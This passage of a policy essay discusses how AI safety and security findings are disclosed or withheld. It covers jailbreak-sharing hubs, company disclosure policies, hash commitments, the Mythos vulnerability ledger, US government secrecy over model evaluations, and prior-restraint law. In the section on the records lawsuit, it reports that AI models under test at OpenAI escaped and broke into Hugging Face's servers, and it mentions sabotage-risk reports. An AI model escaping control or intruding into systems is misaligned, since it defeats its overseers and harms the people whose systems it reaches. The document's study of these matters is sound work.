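The safe harbour would give AI researchers protections that security researchers already have in part. Stanford HAI notes that companies' voluntary promises and safeguards at the US Department of Justice help protect people who test traditional software. HackerOne has asked the department to extend its protection to good-faith AI research and has supported an exemption from copyright restrictions. These protections matter even before publication, because researchers who report a flaw to a company may have to admit that they broke its terms of service to find it.

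The hub is the most original part and the hardest to run. A collection of jailbreaks that still work on several companies' models would be very valuable to an attacker. By default, Project Zero shares its reports only with the vendor, because it has seen wider sharing lead to more leaks, slower patches and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The organisers of an AI hub would also have to decide whether to include small developers, foreign companies and people who run a downloaded model.

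Still, some software flaws affect many vendors, and researchers have found ways to handle them. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to try to notify every affected maintainer before it publishes a flaw that many projects share. Project Zero extended its deadline to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. Coordinating many parties is therefore possible, but it takes longer, and security teams are shortening their deadlines because flaws no longer stay secret for long.

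A limited version of the hub could leave out the dangerous details and share only the type of flaw found in a competitor's model and how to contact the finder. Each developer could then ask the finder for the prompt and test its own models. This version would be slower to use, but a thief who broke into it would get much less.

### What companies have adopted

There is no sign that any leading developer had adopted all three parts of the proposal by late 2026. Many had made a weaker promise to the White House in July 2023, to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI judged the results uneven a year and a half later. The comparison by Muir, Burnat and Joinson used terms from November 2025, so it could have missed later improvements.

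Anthropic has partly adopted coordinated disclosure. In its bug bounty policy, it says it fully supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they discover, and asks them to coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to tell anyone that a vulnerability exists until they have written confirmation from the company. Anthropic sets no deadline for its reply, although the policy also refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises to evaluate good-faith reports promptly, but not to let researchers publish by a certain date.

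Anthropic sets a stricter rule for outside researchers than for itself. When Claude finds a flaw in somebody else's software, the company aims to publish after 30 or 45 days, even if the maintainer never replies. An outsider who finds a flaw in Anthropic's systems is supposed to wait for the company's permission. Anthropic might answer that it cannot vouch for strangers' judgement as it can for its own staff's, but a software maintainer could also say that they cannot vouch for the judgement of Anthropic's staff.

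AI companies seem to accept coordinated disclosure more readily for flaws they find elsewhere than for flaws in their own systems. OpenAI is another example. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced a policy for reporting the security flaws OpenAI finds in other people's software, because the company expected AI to make such reports necessary. But the people who tested OpenAI's own biological safeguards that summer had to sign NDAs that barred them from disclosing even whether they had succeeded.

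Companies could at least let researchers announce that a flaw exists. Project Zero began a trial of this approach for software in July 2025 (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it published the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. The team argues that this hardly helps attackers, who already know that all complex software has flaws. Attackers presumably assume the same about AI safeguards. A dated notice of an unfixed jailbreak would let the public see how long the developer took to deal with it.

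### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute in October 2026 showed that quick repairs do not prevent arguments about a finder's conduct. Cathedral, a start-up founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, sells AI security tools to the government and businesses. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reported that Cathedral's AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

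The two companies agreed on much of what happened. According to a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, 凤凰网科技's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty and reached meeting notes, salary details and staff conversations about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also informed federal officials.

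Anthropic said that Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty's rules, had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems, and had overstated the implications for national security. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Cathedral's draft report presented the findings as a warning to American companies. Alex Stamos, a security executive whom the Post asked to review the draft, thought that the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better.

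Both sides stood to gain from being believed, because Cathedral sells protection against the kind of attack it described and Anthropic depends on customers trusting its security. An outsider would need the system logs to decide who was right about the undisclosed activity, and Anthropic presumably has the most complete set.

The dispute was about business software, not a model, so the ordinary procedure suited it. Cathedral reported the flaws and Anthropic fixed them. But the procedure had no neutral person to decide whether Cathedral had followed the rules. That gap would matter more in a dispute over an AI safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. If the company also decides who has acted in good faith, a researcher with an embarrassing result cannot be confident of protection.

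### The Volkswagen car keys

A finder's deadline also has no special legal force. In 2012, researchers connected with Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a security system several carmakers used in immobilisers, which stop a car from starting without its key. They told the chip's manufacturer that year and Volkswagen in May 2013, according to Bitdefender. A leading security conference had accepted their paper for August.

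Volkswagen asked the researchers to remove the secret algorithm from their paper. When they refused, Volkswagen went to court in England, which it could do because one of them, Flavio Garcia, had moved to the University of Birmingham. The choice of country may have mattered. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, points out that a Dutch court had earlier refused to ban a Radboud paper on weaknesses in the country's public transport card, partly because the university had followed responsible disclosure rules.

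On June 25, 2013, the English High Court granted an interim injunction, a temporary order pending a trial. According to York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, the judge thought that Volkswagen or Thales, the company behind the algorithm, would probably win a claim for misuse of confidential information, because they had raised doubts about the origin of software the researchers had used. The researchers argued that they had disclosed the flaw responsibly and that the public had a strong interest in the paper. The judge accepted that academic freedom was important, but gave more weight to "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars".

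USENIX, the conference's organiser, later explained that the order prohibited the researchers, their institutions and anyone helping them from publishing key sections of the paper. The researchers withdrew it. They said the software containing the algorithm had been on the internet since 2009, so determined thieves could already have had it, though a conference paper would have drawn more attention to it. In a critique excerpted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2013), Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson called the decision censorship and discussed its chilling effect on academics.

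USENIX published the paper in August 2015, after a two-year delay, with one sentence removed. Roel Verdult, one of the researchers, said the sentence explicitly described a component of the system. If someone had helped the two sides find that sentence in 2013, they might have avoided most of the delay. The extra time could have helped the carmakers protect new models, but it could do little for the cars already on the road.

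An AI evaluator might be in a weaker legal position than these researchers, who had signed no contract with Volkswagen. An evaluator who has seen an unreleased model has usually promised to keep what they learn confidential. A judge who delayed a paper because of the risk of car theft would presumably be more concerned about a finding on biological weapons.

The case also shows why it matters who receives the first report. The chip's manufacturer had months to respond, but Volkswagen, whose customers were at risk, had only weeks before it went to court. If an evaluator reports a flaw only to a model's developer, businesses that have built products on the model could likewise complain that they had too little time to respond.

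### Proving later what a finder knew

While the injunction was in force, Verdult, Garcia and Ege published a short notice, *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, in place of the paper. They explained that they could not publish the technical contents, and under the heading "Historical claim" they printed a cryptographic hash of the original paper, a long string of letters and digits. The hash revealed nothing about the contents but could later prove that the paper had existed in exactly that form.

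A hash function turns a document of any length into a fixed-length string of characters. The same document always gives the same string, and even a small change to the document gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, or find a second document that gives the same string. Publishing the string therefore commits the author to a text without revealing it.

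For example, an evaluator might find in March that a model answers 14 of 20 forbidden questions. She writes this in a sentence, adds some random characters, and publishes only the hash of the combined text. In June, after the developer has improved the safeguards, she publishes the sentence and the random characters. Anyone can then hash them and check that the result matches the hash from March. If she had changed the 14 to 19, the hashes would not match. Without the random characters, a reader could work out the score before June by hashing the sentence with every number from 0 to 20 and seeing which one matched.

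A hash cannot prove that the sentence is true. The check would succeed in June even if the evaluator had invented the score in March. A hash also cannot prove that she has revealed everything, because she could publish hashes of two contradictory predictions and reveal only the one that turned out to be right. It cannot force her to reveal anything, and it proves only that the text existed when the hash became public, not that she wrote it then.

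The Volkswagen case shows another weakness. The researchers' hash covered their whole original paper, so readers cannot check the published version against it without the banned sentence. Researchers who expect cuts can avoid this by adding random characters to each paragraph and publishing a separate hash for each. If a court or company later removes one paragraph, readers can still check the others. An evaluator could do this before sending a draft to a developer for review, if the NDA allowed it.

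### The flaws that Claude Mythos found

Anthropic used hashes on a much larger scale after announcing Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company considered the model so good at finding flaws in software that it first gave access only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The flaws the model had found were the evidence for this capability, but more than 99% of them had no patch, so Anthropic could not describe those without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published hashes of documents about several of the flaws and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

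According to Quartz (2026), the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme until May, when Anthropic began letting them share results with regulators, software maintainers and the public, as long as they followed responsible disclosure. Tech Brew reported that an Anthropic spokeswoman said the partners had originally asked for the confidentiality agreements. That is plausible, since a company may not want the public to know how many security flaws a model found in its products.

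Anthropic later set up a public ledger with a hash for each finding that it had reported or planned to report. Before Anthropic tells the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings after the report, and the name of the software and type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company never removes a hash, even for a finding it withdraws. This makes mistakes harder to hide, because outsiders can count the withdrawn entries. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, outsiders can't check the reason. The dates come from Anthropic's records and may be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash, so a sceptic should rely on the day the hash appeared in public.

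The ledger has made Anthropic's original claim about the model more believable. By November 2, Anthropic had asked outside security firms to review 6,376 findings by Mythos and other Claude models, and the firms had confirmed 94.2% as real (Anthropic, 2026). Because Anthropic engaged the firms, this evidence is not fully independent. But maintainers and others had also issued 733 public identifiers for the flaws, and anyone can examine the published ones.

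Repairs have been much slower than discovery. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Maintainers didn't necessarily ignore the rest. Many reports may have been recent, and some could be false alarms, since Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. Maintainers were also receiving more reports than before, and Anthropic says it tries to agree on a manageable pace with each project.

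The case for a strict deadline is weaker when so many flaws remain unfixed. Project Zero could argue that publishing a handful of unfixed flaws made little difference to attackers, but that argument does not extend to thousands. Waiting is also risky, because other people are finding the same bugs. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes several flaws that seem to have been patched before Anthropic reported them. In another case, involving widely used encryption software, a different security company had already supplied a fix.

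Anthropic has so far chosen to wait before publishing overdue findings. About three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and expected 168 more to reach it within a month. In November, Anthropic confirmed that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still unpublished after the deadline, without saying how many, and gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may well have helped overworked volunteers and kept their users safer in the short term. But maintainers who have seen one deadline pass without consequences have less reason to take the next one seriously.

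## What happens when a government wants findings withheld?

A government can keep findings about AI from the public by declining to publish its own test results, asking companies and researchers to withhold theirs, or forbidding publication by law. American officials need far more authority to stop a private citizen from publishing than to keep their own results private, which takes very little. In 2026 the US government mostly withheld its own results and asked others to do the same, so courts have had little chance to examine its reasons.

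### The halt to CAISI's reports

CAISI, the US government's AI testing unit, used to publish some of its evaluations, including reports on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. On June 9, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. The Journal's unnamed sources said the pause would last while officials implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

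President Trump had signed that order a week earlier. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the national security case in general terms, stating that advanced AI makes the country stronger but brings "new national security considerations". The order requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. One of them is the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

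None of this required CAISI to stop publishing. The order does not mention the center's reports. The classified process covers only cyber capabilities, while the Journal described a pause in reports on model reviews generally. Officials may have wanted to decide what was classified before releasing anything more, which would be a sensible reason for a short pause but not a long one.

Secrecy makes the most sense for the test questions, which reveal much more than a score does. An NSA benchmark might include attack techniques or software flaws that only the agency knows about, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to answer them.

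The pause followed two other setbacks for the center. In April, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and did not explain why. National security may therefore be only part of the reason for the pause.

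One of the objections came from Ted Budd, a North Carolina senator in the president's own Republican Party, who wrote to two White House officials on June 26. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he supports the NSA's involvement but asks the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argues that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The administration cannot easily dismiss him as naive about security, because he presents publication as a way to compete with China.

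On July 23, during the pause, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were about to become available for download. They tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. On another test, the American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

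The US government was still willing to publish a detailed report on a foreign model, and to reveal in passing that American models were much better at hacking. The report gives the American results mostly as averages, so a company choosing between two American models would learn little about either. It would learn a good deal about Kimi K3, including that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. If the center keeps publishing only about foreign models, the public will have a long record of Chinese models' faults and almost nothing about American ones.

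One joint report is too little to establish a policy. But there is no sign that CAISI has resumed publishing evaluations of American models, and the NSA has become more important in the meantime. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. VandeHei compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, government test results that the public can't see now help decide which models people can use.

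### The unpublished framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would show the government their most capable models before release. The government could have access for up to 30 days before the developer gave the model to other "trusted partners", whom the two would choose together. By its own terms, the order does not authorise any compulsory licence for new models.

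The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August and kept it private. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the cyber benchmarks and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself. A White House official acknowledged to reporters that the framework was unclassified, and reportedly added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

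On August 4, White House staff went through the AI model evaluation framework with selected companies. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The companies had already seen a draft and sent back changes, but they could not scan or photograph the final version at the meeting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 2026). Even the companies that are supposed to follow the rules are therefore working partly from memory.

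Outsiders know about the framework's contents from leaks. Axios's sources said that it has no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that a model causes before its release. In an earlier Axios *Scoop* (2026), sources also described high-security storage for the models and detailed logs of who uses them. The framework should also contain confidentiality and nondisclosure rules, since the order requires them. A company that has agreed with the government to keep something about a model private may have to remove it from an outside evaluator's report too, and the evaluator might never learn why.

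Smaller AI companies complained that they could not see rules that their larger competitors had helped to edit. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' fear that Washington may be "quietly deciding who gets a head start in the AI race". Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release in September. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) include Public Citizen, which usually favours more business regulation, and the R Street Institute, which usually favours less.

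### The records lawsuit

In *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), dated August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework's complete text and other records. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency wrongly refuses. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued the Commerce Department's export control bureau, the Treasury and two White House offices.

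Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks only for the unclassified procedures, the participants and the legal basis, not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also argues that safety researchers need this information. In July, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into the servers of Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. But none of the researchers studying the escape could find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of behaviour, so they might duplicate the government's work or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has filled.

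The government responded within two weeks of the lawsuit with 132 pages from the White House science office. Marcus (2026) posted images of the first 20, which were almost entirely grey boxes, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The pages showed that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions, but revealed almost nothing about how the government reviews models.

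The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On October 30 the government answered that it would release none of the records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's account of the government's letter, lists what they are:

- a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31
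- a seven-page draft of the executive order, which the government cites as the record covering its legal authority
- 46 pages of correspondence telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before release

The government claimed that three exemptions from the records law applied to the framework. One protects national security secrets, another covers information that a separate law keeps confidential (here a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information), and the last protects the government's internal deliberations and legal advice.

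The national security claim is difficult to reconcile with what the White House official said in August, because that exemption applies only to properly classified information. Officials may have classified the document later, which American rules have long allowed even after someone has requested a record, though under extra conditions. The White House had also shown the framework to companies outside the government, which weakens the claim about internal deliberations. But a judge needs to accept only one of the exemptions to keep the document secret, and American courts usually defer to the government on national security. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes the refusal as coming despite the September agreement.

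Withholding the names of trusted partners is easier to defend than withholding the framework. The government says it derived the names from companies' confidential customer lists, and a foreign spy could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model to work out where to try to steal it. But the framework is a set of rules, which could contain a few sensitive passages and still be mostly publishable. The government says it cannot reasonably separate out even one releasable line from the framework's seven pages.

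### What the British institute publishes

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that a government can publish much more about the same models. In a 2024 account of its approach, AISI said it would publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game its tests.

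The UK's AI Safety Institute published cautiously at first. In May 2024 it reported on five leading models under the codenames Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers learned that some models could answer expert-level questions about chemistry and biology, but not which ones. Codenames let a government warn people about a general trend without embarrassing a company that has volunteered for testing, but they don't help customers much in choosing a model.

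AISI has since become more open, at least about cyberattacks. Digital Today, a South Korean technology publication, reports results in which AISI named the models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos. On the hardest set of hacking exercises, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos 68.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, but no model completed Cooling Tower, a simulation of an industrial control system. AISI has also published results for two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and explained how its tests of single skills differ from its simulated networks.

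These reports weaken the security case for CAISI's silence about American models. A foreign government can learn from a British website how well GPT-5.5 attacks a corporate network. The pause mainly deprives the public of a second opinion, which would be valuable because two institutes can find different things in the same model. The British results are also only as complete as companies allow, and Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute in September.

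Readers still have to take a lot from AISI on trust. Outsiders can't check the quality of any questions it keeps private, and they don't know how many results it has chosen not to publish. AISI does tell them what kinds of information it withholds and why, so they can challenge the policy.

### Nuclear tests

Governments are most secretive about nuclear weapons. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal, has tested whether Anthropic's models could help somebody build a nuclear weapon. A private evaluator would struggle to do this, because marking a model's answers about bomb design requires knowing the right answers, which are classified.

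Anthropic discussed nuclear testing in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (a system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities and tests). The company does not run its own nuclear evaluations or publish the results of the government's. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gives even Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Readers therefore learn that the tests took place and influenced Anthropic's safeguards, but not how the models performed.

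In August 2025, Anthropic did publish a figure from this partnership. With the NNSA's help, it had built a filter to distinguish dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors, and the filter was right about 96% of the time in early tests. That figure measures the filter's accuracy and isn't evidence of how dangerous the model is without a filter.

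This much secrecy is probably right for the questions and answers, which would stay dangerous for decades. It is less clear why the NNSA could not publish a short verdict without technical detail, such as whether a model helps a competent physicist more than a library does. Neither the public nor other developers can currently tell whether nuclear risk from these models has grown since 2024. An American evaluator who wanted to provide this information would also face an unusual law on nuclear secrets, which led to the US government's most famous attempt to stop a magazine article.

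### The NSA's request on cryptography

Asking someone else to hold back is more delicate, since they can refuse. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, messages and most other internet traffic. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, reports that the agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with the NSA.

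According to VandeHei, the affair began in the summer, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. These findings came from the developers, but the government would have the same reasons to approach an outside evaluator who had made them.

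VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had then stopped. Reuters later reported that all three had paused, according to Faisal's (2026) summary in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*. Anthropic had reportedly been on hold since October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November. All of these accounts depend on anonymous sources.

In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

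The statement resembles Project Zero's early notices of unfixed software flaws. That approach works fairly well here because organisations can do something useful without the technical details. They can move to the newer standards, as the NSA had urged in a public warning a few days earlier. But changing the encryption in a bank or a hospital can take years, and the people in charge need to know how urgent it is. The companies' assurance that there is no immediate threat depends on mathematics that outside cryptographers cannot check.

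A pause in research is also a much bigger step than a delay in publication. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the field's foundations, objected to it that month in an essay called *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous results carefully, but she opposes slowing the research because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

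The joint statement supports Goldwasser on this point. If two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, a third group could find them too, and might not tell anyone. A pause at three American companies would then leave defenders knowing less than the attackers they are preparing for. The NSA could reply that few organisations have comparable models and computing power, so a pause might gain a year to replace old systems. Whether it would depends on how far behind the next competitor is, and neither side can be sure of that. Goldwasser's position has the advantage of not relying on an accurate guess.

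### Voluntary review in the 1980s

The NSA made a similar request of university researchers more than 40 years ago. Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all serious work on codes in secret. Then academics began to publish, and in 1976 and 1977 researchers at Stanford and MIT described public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a key. This alarmed the NSA. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently on his own initiative, wrote to an engineering society to warn that its conferences might break weapons export laws. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but lifted the order after protests.

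The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a more orderly arrangement. At the agency's urging, the American Council on Education, a body representing universities, convened a group of academics and an NSA lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial in which researchers would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publishing them. The agency would explain any objections as far as it could, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements. Researchers could still publish even if the agency objected.

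Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought even voluntary review would discourage people from working on cryptography, just when businesses were starting to need it to protect their data.

The review did little harm and probably little good. Some researchers submitted their papers and others ignored the scheme. The NSA asked for few changes, and the practice faded as academic cryptography grew. The agency seems to have overestimated the danger of open research, or at least underestimated its benefits, because the methods that academics developed in public came to protect online shopping, banking and much of the government's own work. Outsiders can't rule out that publication also deprived the NSA of some foreign intelligence, since the agency would not have announced the loss.

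Two differences limit how far the comparison supports voluntary review. In 1981 the NSA had to persuade hundreds of academics, many of them abroad, and could never have reached them all. Today it can reach a large share of the most advanced work by calling three companies. Those companies also find it harder to refuse, because they depend on the government in several ways, while a tenured professor had little to fear from the NSA. Protect Democracy's complaint describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export control power to make Anthropic suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes. After that, a company might treat even a polite government request as close to an order.

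According to Faisal's summary of the Reuters story, the NSA has shown AI companies proposals to require security clearances for people doing sensitive code-breaking work in the industry. The proposals would also give the agency the first look at significant findings and limit how far commercial users could use AI to search for weaknesses in encryption. A compulsory first look could be much stricter than the 1981 scheme, depending on what the agency could do after seeing the findings.

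### When the government goes to court

American courts call an order that bans publication in advance a prior restraint, and they are more reluctant to allow it than to allow punishment afterwards. The Supreme Court established the principle in *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931, though it suggested an exception for facts such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the government tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. Justice Potter Stewart thought the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

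A case about the hydrogen bomb came closest to meeting that test. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had signed no agreement with the government. He had worked out the design from encyclopedias, unclassified documents, visits to weapons plants and interviews, partly to show that nuclear secrecy mainly discouraged public debate.

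The government could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The act also lets the government ask a court to prevent disclosure. In March, Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that the danger of mistakenly allowing publication, which could contribute to a nuclear war, outweighed the harm of mistakenly infringing the magazine's rights.

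The judge made the same sort of estimate as an evaluator who asks how much a publication would help an attacker. He gave so much weight to how bad a disaster would be that he did not need to think it was likely. Applied to AI, that reasoning could justify banning almost any finding that someone could connect to a pandemic, however little the finding would help to cause one.

The injunction lasted about six months. While the magazine appealed, other people tried to work out the secret, and a researcher found reports containing sensitive weapons information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer interested in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information as the article. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* printed Morland's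 article in its November issue. As with the bird flu papers, the dispute drew far more attention to the information than the article alone would have.

The government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the injunction was constitutional. The case shows that a judge may ban a publication when the feared harm is great enough and a specific law supports the ban. Congress has passed no comparable law making biological or cyber findings secret from the moment they are created. Without such a law, a government that wanted to stop an independent researcher from publishing a jailbreak for biological weapons would probably have to meet something like Stewart's test. But a researcher who got a model to produce an accurate nuclear bomb design might be holding information that is secret under the Atomic Energy Act, even though no one had given it to them.

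A researcher who wins the right to publish could still be prosecuted for doing so. It is a crime to publish certain classified information about codes and communications intelligence, even for someone who never promised to keep it secret. The NSA could not easily use that law against an outsider who independently discovered mathematics that the government had not classified, but the threat of prosecution might make a cautious university delay publication.

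### Why a signature matters

Morland was able to publish after fighting the government for six months. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, lost his case even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that his book contained no classified information. When he joined the agency in 1968, he had promised not to publish anything about it without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, which criticised the CIA's conduct during the fall of Saigon, without submitting it for review.

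In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against former CIA officer Frank Snepp in *Snepp v. United States*, without hearing oral argument. The majority held that Snepp had broken the trust that came with his job, and that the agency could not protect its sources if each former officer decided alone what was safe to print. The Court ordered him to give the government all his profits from his book and to submit future writing about the agency for approval. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, objecting that the Court was punishing a man who had harmed no legitimate government interest in secrecy.

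The government had to prove that Morland's article was dangerous, but it only had to prove that Snepp had skipped the review. Whether an AI evaluator can publish a finding could therefore depend on what the evaluator has signed. Suppose two researchers discover that a model can break a widely used cipher. One has only used a public account, so the government would need extraordinary evidence to stop her from publishing. The other holds a security clearance, which required him to sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government, usually for life. If his paper drew on his classified work, he would probably have to submit it for review before publishing, and he could be punished for skipping the review even if the paper contained no secrets.

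A confidentiality agreement with a company has a similar effect, although the company must enforce it as an ordinary contract. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that freedom of the press did not protect a newspaper from being sued for breaking a promise of confidentiality. An evaluator with an NDA from OpenAI and a clearance from the NSA could need permission from both before publishing.

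The proposed security clearances would therefore put researchers who are now in Morland's position into Snepp's, and the government would not have to persuade a judge that any particular finding was dangerous. The classified benchmarks in the June order could have the same effect on evaluators. An organisation that accepted them would learn what the government tests for, which would help it look for the same problems, but it might later struggle to prove that one of its own results did not draw on the classified material. An evaluator that wants to keep its right to publish could obtain clearances for a few staff and keep them apart from the team that writes its public reports.

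## Can a redacted report still be trusted?

When a company removes something from a report, readers have to judge the conclusions by what is left. They can judge them better if an outsider has read the missing passages and can describe them. Since October 2025, METR has served as that outsider in reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, a report on four companies, and an investigation of an incident at OpenAI. The terms differed each time, as did what readers could learn about the cuts.

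### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic explains why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It says it cuts text from the public version of the Claude Mythos Preview report if the text would increase the risk of misuse, or if it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". In the second case, Anthropic is weighing its own interest in secrecy against the public's interest in disclosure, so an outside opinion on the result is worth having.

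Anthropic first asked for such an opinion in August 2025, when it gave METR the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had cut, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts fairly balanced the interests of the company and the public, and whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

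The cuts were fairly small. They removed details about how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how one generation of models differs from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR thought the cuts were justified and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could be confident that the unmarked passages were complete.

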